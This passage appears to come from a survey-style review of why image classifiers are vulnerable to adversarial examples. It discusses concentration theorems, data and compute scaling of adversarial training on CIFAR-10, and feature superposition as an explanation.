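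Because the experimenter knows exactly how the noise is distributed, a theorem limits how far the noisy copies can be from errors for any classifier. If the error rate on noisy copies is μ, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), and only a flat boundary reaches this limit. With σ = 0.1, a median distance of 0.5 requires an error rate below about three in ten million. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were close to the limit for their error rates. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved errors farther from the noisy copies mainly by lowering the error rate.

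This constraint is real, but it applies to noisy pictures. A clean photograph is not a typical noisy copy of itself, so a network could in principle be robust around clean photographs and still fail under heavy noise. The adversarially trained network showed a small effect of this kind, since its errors were farther from its clean pictures than a flat boundary would put them. Randomised smoothing uses the same expression to guarantee a distance within which the majority label cannot change.

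### How spread out are photographs?

The general theorems apply only if the data are spread widely enough. Gilmer and colleagues made an early check on MNIST by looking for a set that contains 1% of the digits but is as far as possible from the others. They built the set by taking the digits at the extreme end of a direction in which the digits vary a lot. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, and the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. So the geometry of the digits doesn't rule out a classifier with a similar error rate whose errors are five times as far away.

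Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, made this kind of check systematic. They estimated the smallest share of pictures that can lie within the budget of an error set of a given size, since no classifier with that error rate can have a smaller share of vulnerable pictures. Nobody can search through all possible sets, so for ℓ∞ budgets they considered only sets made up of everything outside a collection of boxes. They proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the number of boxes and the number of sample pictures grow together at suitable rates.

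On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other standard datasets, the best robust networks of the time were, in most settings, much less robust than concentration allows. The researchers concluded that concentration can't be the only reason for the vulnerability. They add that an error set that would allow high robustness in theory may not belong to any classifier that a learning algorithm could find, so the gap doesn't prove that a more robust network can be trained.

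Fawzi and colleagues found a similar gap with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, using d = 100. Their theorem implies that an attacker can fool any classifier on a quarter of the pictures by changing each by at most 10% of its length. Their attacks needed changes of about 0.02% for ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, which is still one-fiftieth of the theorem's limit.

The assumption of bounded density holds up worst. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the cube a class of photographs occupies. They fitted a box around all the pictures in each class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies most, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of dimensions. On 32 × 32 photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged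 0.80. At 96 × 96 it averaged 2.91, so the share of the cube a class occupies shrinks faster than exponentially as n grows. The paper also corrects a misprint in Shafahi and colleagues' formula.

Any class that fits inside such a box must have a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere. With λ = 0.80, the theorem gives no guarantee until the attacker changes a typical pixel value by about half its full range. The estimates of λ are rough, because the team had to generate most of the pictures by flipping, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals per class. But λ would have to be more than two thousand times smaller for the theorem to cover the attacks that succeeded in their experiments.

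Classes that occupy a small volume can still lie side by side, so robustness also depends on how far apart they are. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* finds that images from different classes are very rarely close together in the standard datasets, and proves that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists if the classes are well separated. This classifier chooses whichever class is closer to the input. Its score changes gradually between the classes, so no small perturbation can change its answer. However, building it requires knowing the full extent of each class. Training images are a poor substitute, because a new photograph of a cat is often closer, pixel by pixel, to some training photograph of a dog than to any of a cat.

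The theorems also describe most points in a region, and natural images may not be typical. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that if natural images all sit near the middle of their class's region, the argument doesn't explain why they have adversarial examples, even if nearly all the region's volume is close to the boundary.

Human vision is the most familiar evidence against the assumptions, because a theorem about every possible classifier applies to people too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small perturbations don't fool people, no smooth generator with a very high-dimensional input can describe natural images. When the input has d = 100 dimensions, the limit on robustness is still loose enough to be consistent with human performance.

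The correct labelling of pictures is a classifier, so the theorems of Fawzi and Shafahi apply to it too. At any budget where they guarantee that most pictures have a neighbour with a different label, the true labels would also change, and a changed picture with a new true label is not an adversarial example. If the true labels stay fixed within the budget, as researchers intend, then some assumption of the theorems must be false at that budget. These two theorems therefore can't show that ordinary adversarial examples are inevitable. The theorem of Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody avoids this problem because it counts only inputs that are misclassified according to their own true labels. However, it doesn't settle whether photographs are concentrated enough for it to apply, and later measurements suggest that they are not.

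If the data are concentrated and a classifier makes errors, most inputs are close to an error. Nobody has shown that photographs are concentrated enough for this to hold at the usual perturbation budgets, so there is no proof that a robust image classifier is impossible.

### Networks with random weights

Networks' own structure may make them fragile, since the geometry of photographs doesn't. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks are typically fragile even before training. Earlier theorems covered random fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, and a 2025 theorem covered convolutional networks, but for larger perturbations.

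The new theorem applies to two-class networks with a fixed number of layers, widths that shrink by at least a constant factor from layer to layer, and weights drawn at random from the usual starting distribution. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. For any input with values no larger than 1, a single gradient step of a fixed length flips the network's answer with probability at least 95%. If most of the N input values are not close to zero, this step is on the order of 1/√N of the input's length. For a CIFAR-10 picture, 1/√N is about 2%, though the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it.

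Daniely and Mehalel explain the idea with an attacker who follows the gradient continuously:

1. The network's output is a number whose sign gives the answer. With high probability, its size is at most some constant a.
2. The gradient at the input has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.
4. Moving that distance along the gradient therefore changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than enough to flip the sign.

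The attack works because the gradient hardly changes along its path, which is close to the linear explanation. The theorem assumes only that the data values are not too large, so concentrated data can't be the reason for this kind of fragility. Fragile features in photographs can't be the reason either, because the network has not been trained on any photographs.

But the theorem shows only that these networks are normally fragile before training, not that they have to stay fragile afterward. An untrained network's answer is arbitrary, so flipping it doesn't turn a correct answer into a mistake. Training then changes the weights, and adversarial training makes networks with similar architectures much harder to fool.

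### Does higher resolution make networks easier to fool?

To isolate the effect of dimension on how easily images can be attacked, Shafahi and colleagues replaced every MNIST pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. They proved that if a given ℓ2 budget defeats every possible classifier on the original digits, a budget b times as large does the same on the enlarged ones. Both budgets allow the same change per pixel, so dimension alone does not affect the limit on robustness. Tanay and Griffin had found a similar result with their enlarged 3s and 7s.

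Ordinary networks became more vulnerable as the digit images were enlarged, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to a weakness in training. For adversarially trained networks, the ℓ2 distance needed to fool them doubled whenever the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool than those trained on 56 × 56 digits, although both types of image have about 3,100 input values. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the variety of the images affects vulnerability more than their dimension does.

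Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of dishes, and AI-generated pictures that a network had to sort by generator. They shrank each picture to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and trained 192 networks, each on one collection at one resolution. They measured the mean squared change in pixel values that an attacker needed to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. From the smallest size to the largest, the change needed to fool the best networks fell about sixfold on dishes and more than twentyfold on the AI-generated pictures.

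The apparent size of the effect depends on the measure. For the dishes, the best network's mean squared perturbation per value fell from 0.000316 to 0.0000568, but the number of values in each picture rose from 12,288 to 480,000, so the total ℓ2 distance rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. If the larger pictures had contained only copied pixels, Shafahi and colleagues' result would lead us to expect a distance of about 12. Attacks therefore became easier relative to the size of the picture, but not in absolute distance.

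A larger photograph also contains detail that the smaller version lacks, so the experiment changed both the number of input values and the amount of fine detail. By Woodward's standard, it can't separate their effects. The extra detail may include the kind of fragile pattern that Ilyas and colleagues described. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. Their results cover many trained networks, including adversarially trained ones, but don't establish a limit for all classifiers.

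### Fewer errors or simpler data

The theorems suggest that a classifier can be made more robust by reducing its error rate or by using data that are less spread out. On the two spheres, Gilmer and colleagues showed that only reducing the error rate can move the errors much farther from the data. Image classifiers don't follow this rule. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are far more robust than ordinary networks, even though they make more mistakes on clean images. Ford and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict the theorems, because current networks may not have reached the limits the theorems set. But these limits offer little guidance for improving a network that is well short of them.

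Shafahi and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension of the data, for example by compressing pictures, provided that this doesn't reduce accuracy too much or pack the classes more densely. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested two defences of this general kind, JPEG compression and removing noise from each picture before classifying it. With one common architecture on 256-pixel pictures of dishes, an attacker needed a mean squared change of 0.0000021 with no defence, 0.0000026 with compression and 0.0000039 with noise removal. Adversarial training raised the required change to 0.0000865.

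Fawzi and colleagues come closest to a construction. They replace each input with the nearest picture that a generator can produce, then classify that picture. They proved that an unrestricted attack must then move the input at least half as far as an attack that stays among the generated pictures. Their defence has the same weaknesses as others that move pictures back to the data manifold. On CIFAR-10, attacks that stayed among the generated pictures fooled even the adversarially trained network at less than a tenth of the distance the theorem allows.

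## Shortage of data, model size and compute

If photographs do allow a robust classifier, researchers may have lacked the means to find one. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) gave four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much training data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet thought of the right algorithm. The explanations based on data and computation are the easiest to test, because anyone with the budget can add more of either and measure the result. Adding more data and computation has produced most of the gains in robustness on CIFAR-10 since 2018.

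### Why robustness takes more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a task with two classes, +1 and −1, in which each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs of class +1 form a bell-shaped cloud around a centre θ, and inputs of class −1 form an identical cloud around −θ. A typical entry of θ is about 1 or −1, but the noise in each number can be much larger, with a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times the fourth root of d. The learner has to estimate θ from labelled examples.

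A single example is enough for a clean accuracy of 99%. The learner can use the example itself as the weights of a linear classifier, after reversing the signs if it came from class −1. Robustness to an ℓ∞ budget of ε takes far more. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm does little better than guessing on attacked inputs if the number of examples n is below

c · ε²√d / log d

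where c is a constant. A number proportional to ε²√d is enough, so the limit is nearly exact. It holds however much computing power the learner has.

This happens because small changes add up, as in the linear explanation. With d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 picture, σ = 3.7 and ε = 0.5, each weight taken from a single example is 1 or −1 plus an error of about 3.7. On a clean input these errors mostly cancel, and the classifier is wrong only about 0.01% of the time. But an attacker shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, where the errors don't cancel, and the classifier gets 98% of attacked inputs wrong. Averaging ten examples reduces the error in each weight to about 1.2, and the classifier gets only about 0.02% of attacked inputs wrong.

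A better learning algorithm can't avoid the problem. With too few examples, every entry of the best estimate of θ is smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. The two classes then look identical to any learner that has seen only those examples. The same two perturbations work against every learner trained on the same examples, which is another possible reason why attacks transfer between networks.

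In this model, a classifier built from the true θ would be almost perfect under attack, so the only obstacle is a lack of examples. In the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy and robustness conflicted even for a classifier built from the exact data distribution.

The gap also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second task in which every input value is +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough for robustness. Handwritten digits are almost black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of training images they needed. The rounding step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

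Real networks show signs of a data shortage. An adversarially trained network classified nearly all attacked CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly, but only 47% of attacked test pictures. Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. As they added pictures, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

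### Unlabelled and synthetic pictures

The obvious remedy is more training pictures, but labelling them is expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the two-cloud task the extra examples don't need labels. A learner needs only enough labelled examples for an ordinary classifier, which can then label the rest. They did the same with CIFAR-10:

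1. Train an ordinary network on the 50,000 labelled training pictures.
2. Use it to label 500,000 similar pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

The new network had a robust accuracy of 62.5% under the strongest attack tried, compared with 55.4% for a leading earlier method. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. The guessed labels worked almost as well as true ones. On SVHN, using the true labels instead raised accuracy by at most one percentage point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached the same conclusion, finding that unlabelled pictures gave over 95% of the improvement that labelled ones gave.

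Carmon and colleagues also trained a network on the enlarged set in the ordinary way, and it reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. So a lack of data at this scale doesn't explain why ordinary networks are fragile, though it helps explain why adversarial training works so much better on training pictures than on new ones.

The next step was to generate the extra pictures. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) trained image generators only on the original CIFAR-10 training set and used their pictures to reach a robust accuracy of 66.1%. Even unrealistic pictures made from random numbers helped somewhat. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same training method but used a newer diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step.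 With 50 million synthetic pictures, it reached 70.7%.

| Extra CIFAR-10 training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best result by 2020) | 85.3% | 57.1% | AutoAttack |
| 500,000 real, unlabelled (Carmon and colleagues) | 89.7% | 62.5% | PGD |
| 100 million synthetic (Gowal and colleagues) | 88.7% | 66.1% | AutoAttack |
| 50 million synthetic, better generator (Wang and colleagues) | 93.3% | 70.7% | AutoAttack |

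These networks also differed in size and length of training, and AutoAttack is usually harder to withstand than PGD, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of data. Wang and colleagues isolated it by training the same mid-sized network for a fixed time with different numbers of synthetic pictures. Its best robust accuracy was 54.4% with none, 58.9% with 100,000, 62.8% with 500,000 and 64.5% with 50 million. Without synthetic pictures, robust accuracy peaked about a quarter of the way through training and then fell to 45.3%. This decline, called robust overfitting, disappeared with 500,000 or more synthetic pictures.

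Image quality also mattered. A million crude images, generated in five steps, gave 57.8%, while a million generated in twenty steps gave 63.4%.

Increasing the number of images beyond 500,000 brought only small gains, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network being too small to use them all. Training the same network for longer, with larger batches, raised its robust accuracy to 67.3%, but reaching 70.7% required a much larger network.

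### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Mathematicians have a theorem about how large a network has to be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of ℓ2 distance between inputs. If the constant is small, a small perturbation can't change the scores by much. Suppose a function with p adjustable parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Then its Lipschitz constant is, up to logarithmic factors, at least of the order of

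√( nd / p )

In general, n parameters are enough to fit n examples. Fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n or d, takes about nd parameters, or d times as many. The theorem assumes that the parameters are not enormous and that the inputs come from a concentrated distribution, or a mixture of such distributions. The idea of the proof is easiest to see with random labels:

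1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L, and give each of the n inputs a label of +1 or −1 at random.
2. Because the data are concentrated, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Either the inputs where it equals +1 or those where it equals −1 must therefore be extremely rare, with a probability of about e^(−d/L²) at most.
3. The chance that the function matches all n labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²).
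4. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. One of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

For CIFAR-10, n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. Wang and colleagues reached 70.7% robust accuracy with a network of 267 million parameters, which is above this threshold. But Bartoldson and colleagues later reached 71.6% with 79 million, about half of nd, so robust accuracy doesn't jump when a network passes the threshold.

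Counting synthetic pictures changes the result. The most robust network of Bartoldson and colleagues has 366 million parameters and was trained on 300 million different synthetic pictures. Its nd is therefore about 2,500 times its number of parameters. This doesn't contradict the law, which applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on the training pictures falls as the number of synthetic pictures rises.

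The right value of d is also uncertain. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with an "effective dimension", the number of ways realistic pictures vary. Salvatore and colleagues estimate this at about 20 for a CIFAR-10 class. With d = 20, the law would require only a million parameters for the original training set and 6 billion for 300 million pictures. We therefore can't use the law to tell whether today's robust networks are large enough.

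Bubeck and Sellke made a similar estimate, which they called highly speculative, for MNIST. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law implies that a robust model needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke suggested that 10 to 100 billion parameters would be needed. Robust networks at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion.

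Having enough parameters doesn't make a model robust. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function with n(d + 1) parameters that stores all n training examples, each with d coordinates, and puts a smooth bump of the right height at each one. It fits the data smoothly, but when inputs are spread over a high-dimensional sphere, it returns zero for almost every new input because new inputs are far from all the stored ones. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites another example, by Bombari and colleagues, in which one simple type of model stays fragile however many parameters it has, while another becomes robust with about nd parameters.

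The factor d also depends on the assumption of concentration, which photographs may not satisfy. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption, but Peter notes that its bound is only about √(n/p), without the factor d. He proves that a weaker form of concentration is enough to keep the original bound if the number of parameters isn't much larger than the number of examples. He also reports that in July 2026 Shmalo proved the original conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with parameters of any size. These results extend the law to more cases, but they don't show that it applies to photographs. The law also concerns ℓ2 distance, while most of the CIFAR-10 results use ℓ∞.

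### When finding the classifier is the hard part

Even with enough data and parameters, finding a robust classifier might take too much computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that, for a broad range of tasks where a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples. The learner tries every candidate and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors under attack, but the number of candidates can be exponential in the input dimension d.

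They then constructed a task that a simple linear classifier learns easily and for which a robust classifier exists. They proved that algorithms that learn from averages over the data, rather than from individual examples, need an exponential number of steps to find a robust classifier. These algorithms include the usual forms of gradient descent.

A second construction, in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), is simpler. Inputs in one class are truly random bit strings, and inputs in the other come from a generator whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know its secret key. Each input also contains one extra number that reveals the label. An ordinary learner can read that number, but an attacker can erase it with a small change. The learner then has to tell the two kinds of string apart. This is easy with the key,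 but without it no efficient algorithm can do much better than guessing, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

Nobody has shown that the classes in photographs are hidden in this way, and human vision suggests that they aren't. But the theorems prove that a task can be easy to learn and have a robust solution that a few examples would identify, even though finding that solution is impractical.

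The success of synthetic pictures also suggests that a shortage of data was not the only problem. The generators learned from the same 50,000 pictures as the classifiers, so their output can't contain information about cats or trucks beyond what was in those pictures and in the generators' design. The original training set must have contained useful information that adversarial training had not been extracting.

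### The price of human-level robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues set out to measure how much more robustness these methods could deliver. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They measured quality by FID, a standard score that is zero when a collection of synthetic pictures matches the real ones statistically. From more than 200 training runs they derived a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from the resources used in training:

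L = A / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

- L is a loss that combines errors on clean and attacked test pictures.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training pictures.
- A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48 when the synthetic pictures are perfect. With the best generator they used, B is about 7.5 and E about 0.56.

A second formula converts the loss L into robust accuracy, as 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L. Their largest network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. For this network, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which add up to a loss of 0.695 and a predicted robust accuracy of about 74%. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, three points above the result of Wang and colleagues, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

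The formula also predicts that further gains would be slow. Doubling both the size of the network and the number of pictures takes four times as much computation and adds only about 1.5 percentage points. Even an infinitely large network trained on unlimited pictures from the best generator would reach only about 84%, or about 90% if the synthetic pictures were perfect.

Reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with perfect training images. They estimate that 25,000 of the leading chips of the time would need 3,000 years to do this. Their own largest run took a little over 10²¹ operations, so reaching human performance would take several hundred million times as many.

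The scaling law implied that Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images for the amount of computation they spent. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained the smaller 79-million-parameter network on more images with the same computation, and its robust accuracy was almost one percentage point higher. This result supports the scaling law near the conditions in which they fitted it. The plateau is much less certain, because it requires extrapolating by nine orders of magnitude in computation and to a quality of synthetic image that no generator had reached. A second version of the law, which fits the same experiments about as well, has E = 0.52 and a limit of about 87%.

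### When the attacked picture no longer shows a cat

A limit below 100% could mean that the training method is inadequate, or that some attacked pictures no longer show what their labels say. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team labelled each picture and marked their confidence as low or high, and GPT-4 was the fourth rater. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid.

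The attack had made 39% of the invalid pictures look like another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid pictures were too unclear to identify. The people also had trouble with some of the unaltered versions, which are only 32 pixels wide, but their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked ones.

Assuming the people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the plateau that the scaling law predicts. Bartoldson and colleagues take this agreement as support for both estimates. The support is weak because the study had only three raters, all from the team, and the predicted plateau changes by several points with the choice of formula. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, so the 90.46% does not measure how well people would do against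 attacks designed to fool them.

Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. Invalid test pictures therefore explain part of the network's shortfall, but a gap of about 17 points remains. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that the weaker attack used in training can produce invalid pictures, in which case the network learns from wrong labels.

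### Results since 2024

The scaling law describes one family of networks, WideResNets, and a different design can change the resources needed for a given level of robustness. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to compare. Earlier attempts to make transformers robust on small datasets had fallen short of WideResNets. Wu and colleagues attributed this to overfitting and trained their transformers on the 50 million synthetic pictures that Wang and colleagues had made.

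A transformer with a third as many parameters as Wang and colleagues' best network scored 71.3% after the same number of passes, compared with that network's 70.7%. Using a larger transformer raised the score to 72.2%, and training the smaller one for three times as long raised it to 72.5%. The larger one reached 74.97% when trained for five times as long.

Its clean accuracy was 95.76%, about the same as that of the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the studies by Ilyas and by Salvatore. In 2020, the most robust network trained without extra data had managed only 85.3%. Much of the clean accuracy that adversarial training used to cost was therefore due to a shortage of data and computation, and not to an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. (The best ordinary networks are more accurate still, at close to 100%.)

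This explanation has led to larger gains than any other. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy rose from 57.1% to 75.0% as researchers added synthetic images, used larger networks and trained for longer. The explanation also meets Woodward's standard unusually well, because it predicts how much robustness will change with each of these quantities, and experiments have confirmed the predictions over the range tested. But the gains all depend on adversarial training, and data shortage doesn't explain why a network needs hundreds of millions of images to become even this robust. At the rate in Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, going from 74% to 80% would take several thousand times as much compute, with images as good as the best they had.

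## Crowded internal features and oversized class regions

More data and computation make adversarial training work better, but they don't explain what is wrong with an ordinary network. One recent explanation is that a trained network stores more features than it has room for, so the features interfere with each other. Another is that it assigns far too much of the space of possible pictures to each class. Each explanation involves a quantity that researchers can estimate and might try to reduce.

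### More features than dimensions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, one per unit. Researchers who study how networks work internally often treat a feature, such as "pointed ears", as a direction in the space of these lists. The stronger the feature, the farther the list extends in that direction, and later layers can compute the feature's strength from that distance.

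A layer with 20 units can hold only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, some directions must overlap, and the reading for one feature picks up a little of the others. This is called superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also require, for superposition, that a single decoder can still recover each feature with acceptable error.

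Two features can even share a single dimension. The layer stores the strength of one as a positive number and that of the other as a negative number. One ReLU unit reads the positive part and another reads the negative part, and both outputs are correct as long as the two features never occur together. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, that is, when most inputs contain few of them.

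Crowded features become a problem when someone chooses the input deliberately. Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, spread as evenly as possible. Two directions then typically overlap by about 0.2, so a feature of strength 1 raises or lowers the reading of any other by about 0.2. Suppose also that the detector for pointed ears subtracts 0.5 from its reading and passes on the result only if it is positive.

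- **Ordinary picture:** There are no ears, but two other features have strength 1. They add at most 0.4 to the reading, so the detector stays at zero.
- **Attacked picture:** There are still no ears, but an attacker changes each of the 99 other features by 0.05, up where the overlap is positive and down where it is negative. Each change adds only 0.01 to the reading. Together they add 0.99, and the detector reports ears at a strength of 0.49.

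The attacker's change has an ℓ2 length of about 0.5 (0.05 × √99). Drawing real ears strong enough to give the same reading would take a change about twice as long. With evenly spread features, the best attack of a given length moves a reading √(features per dimension) times as far as changing that feature alone. Here, that factor is √5 ≈ 2.2. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels. Superposition adds a reason why the ear detector responds to unrelated features.

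### Toy networks with known features

Nelson Elhage and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 on networks so small that every feature was known. As superposition set in, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took the experiment further. Their network compresses a list x of 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to rebuild it:

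x′ = ReLU( Wᵀ W x + b )

W is a table of weights whose 100 columns are the feature directions, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. The direction has a length close to 1 for a feature the network stores and close to 0 for one it doesn't. The sum of all the squared weights therefore roughly equals the number of stored features. Dividing that sum by the 20 hidden dimensions gives the number of features per dimension, and a result above 1 means superposition.

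Gorton and Lewis varied the number of features per dimension by changing the training data. They trained 30 networks on inputs in which each feature was present with a probability between 10% and 100%. Networks trained on sparser features represented more of them in their 20 units. Gorton and Lewis then attacked each network with a single gradient step, a tenth as long as a typical input, and measured how badly it rebuilt the list of features. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. With the earlier team's attack, the correlation was about 0.99.

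The one exception was that vulnerability dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs, like the two that share one dimension, possibly because each feature then overlaps with only one other and the attacker has few overlaps to add up. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but they suspect that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs on which the networks are tested, so it is not quite an intervention in Woodward's sense. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should make the sparse networks look more robust than they are, because fewer of their ReLU units are active and can pass on a perturbation. If so, the effect of superposition is larger than measured.

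They also ran the experiment in the other direction, training networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In one closely compared pair, the overlaps in the ordinary network were on average twice as strong as in the robust one. This shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition, but it is weaker evidence that superposition causes vulnerability, because the training could have reduced both independently. Some of the robust networks were more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict.

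### Attacks that follow the overlaps

A network that only reconstructs its input can't misclassify anything, so Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a toy classifier in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contains a block of numbers for each class, and the correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest total. The network has to pass the input through a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the labeling rule is known, the team could recompute the correct label after each attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct label.

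If Wₑ is the table of weights leading into the hidden layer and w_c is the direction along which the network reads the evidence for class c, the best ℓ2 attack for raising class k relative to class j points along

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ ( w_k − w_j )

When the directions overlap, this perturbation also changes the evidence for classes unrelated to j or k. The perturbations PGD found matched the formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. But the formula is the gradient of a linear classifier and would describe the best attack equally well if no directions overlapped, so the close match doesn't show that overlap makes the network vulnerable.

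Better evidence comes from changing the amount of crowding. When the hidden layer had one dimension for every class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With more classes than dimensions, robust accuracy fell steeply:

| Size of hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
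| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, but that can't be the whole reason. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions, but 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

The same toy task suggests why attacks transfer. When the input numbers varied independently, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When neighbouring classes tended to appear together, nearly all the networks settled on the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. With a weaker pattern, in which classes appeared in pairs, 33% transferred. Rotating a whole arrangement doesn't change how well attacks transfer, because the best attack depends only on the angles between the feature directions.

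Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary. Earlier work by Tanay and Griffin supports this caution. Their linear classifiers, trained to tell 3s from 7s, were easy to fool even though they had no hidden layer in which features could be crowded together.

### Superposition in trained image networks

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders instead of counting features directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds a layer's activity from only a few of them at a time. It should make larger errors when the layer holds more overlapping features.

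They trained these autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, one with ordinary ImageNet training and the others with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of dictionary entries in use, the error was lower for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and say they can't think of another change that would lower the error. But robust networks may also respond less to fine detail, which could make their activity simpler and easier to reconstruct, however much the features overlap.

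They also counted the dictionary entries each attack activates. In the network's last stage, clean images activated 126 entries on average and PGD images activated 351, which is expected if PGD works through many overlapping features. Images from the one-step FGSM attack activated only 128, so this can't be how every attack works.

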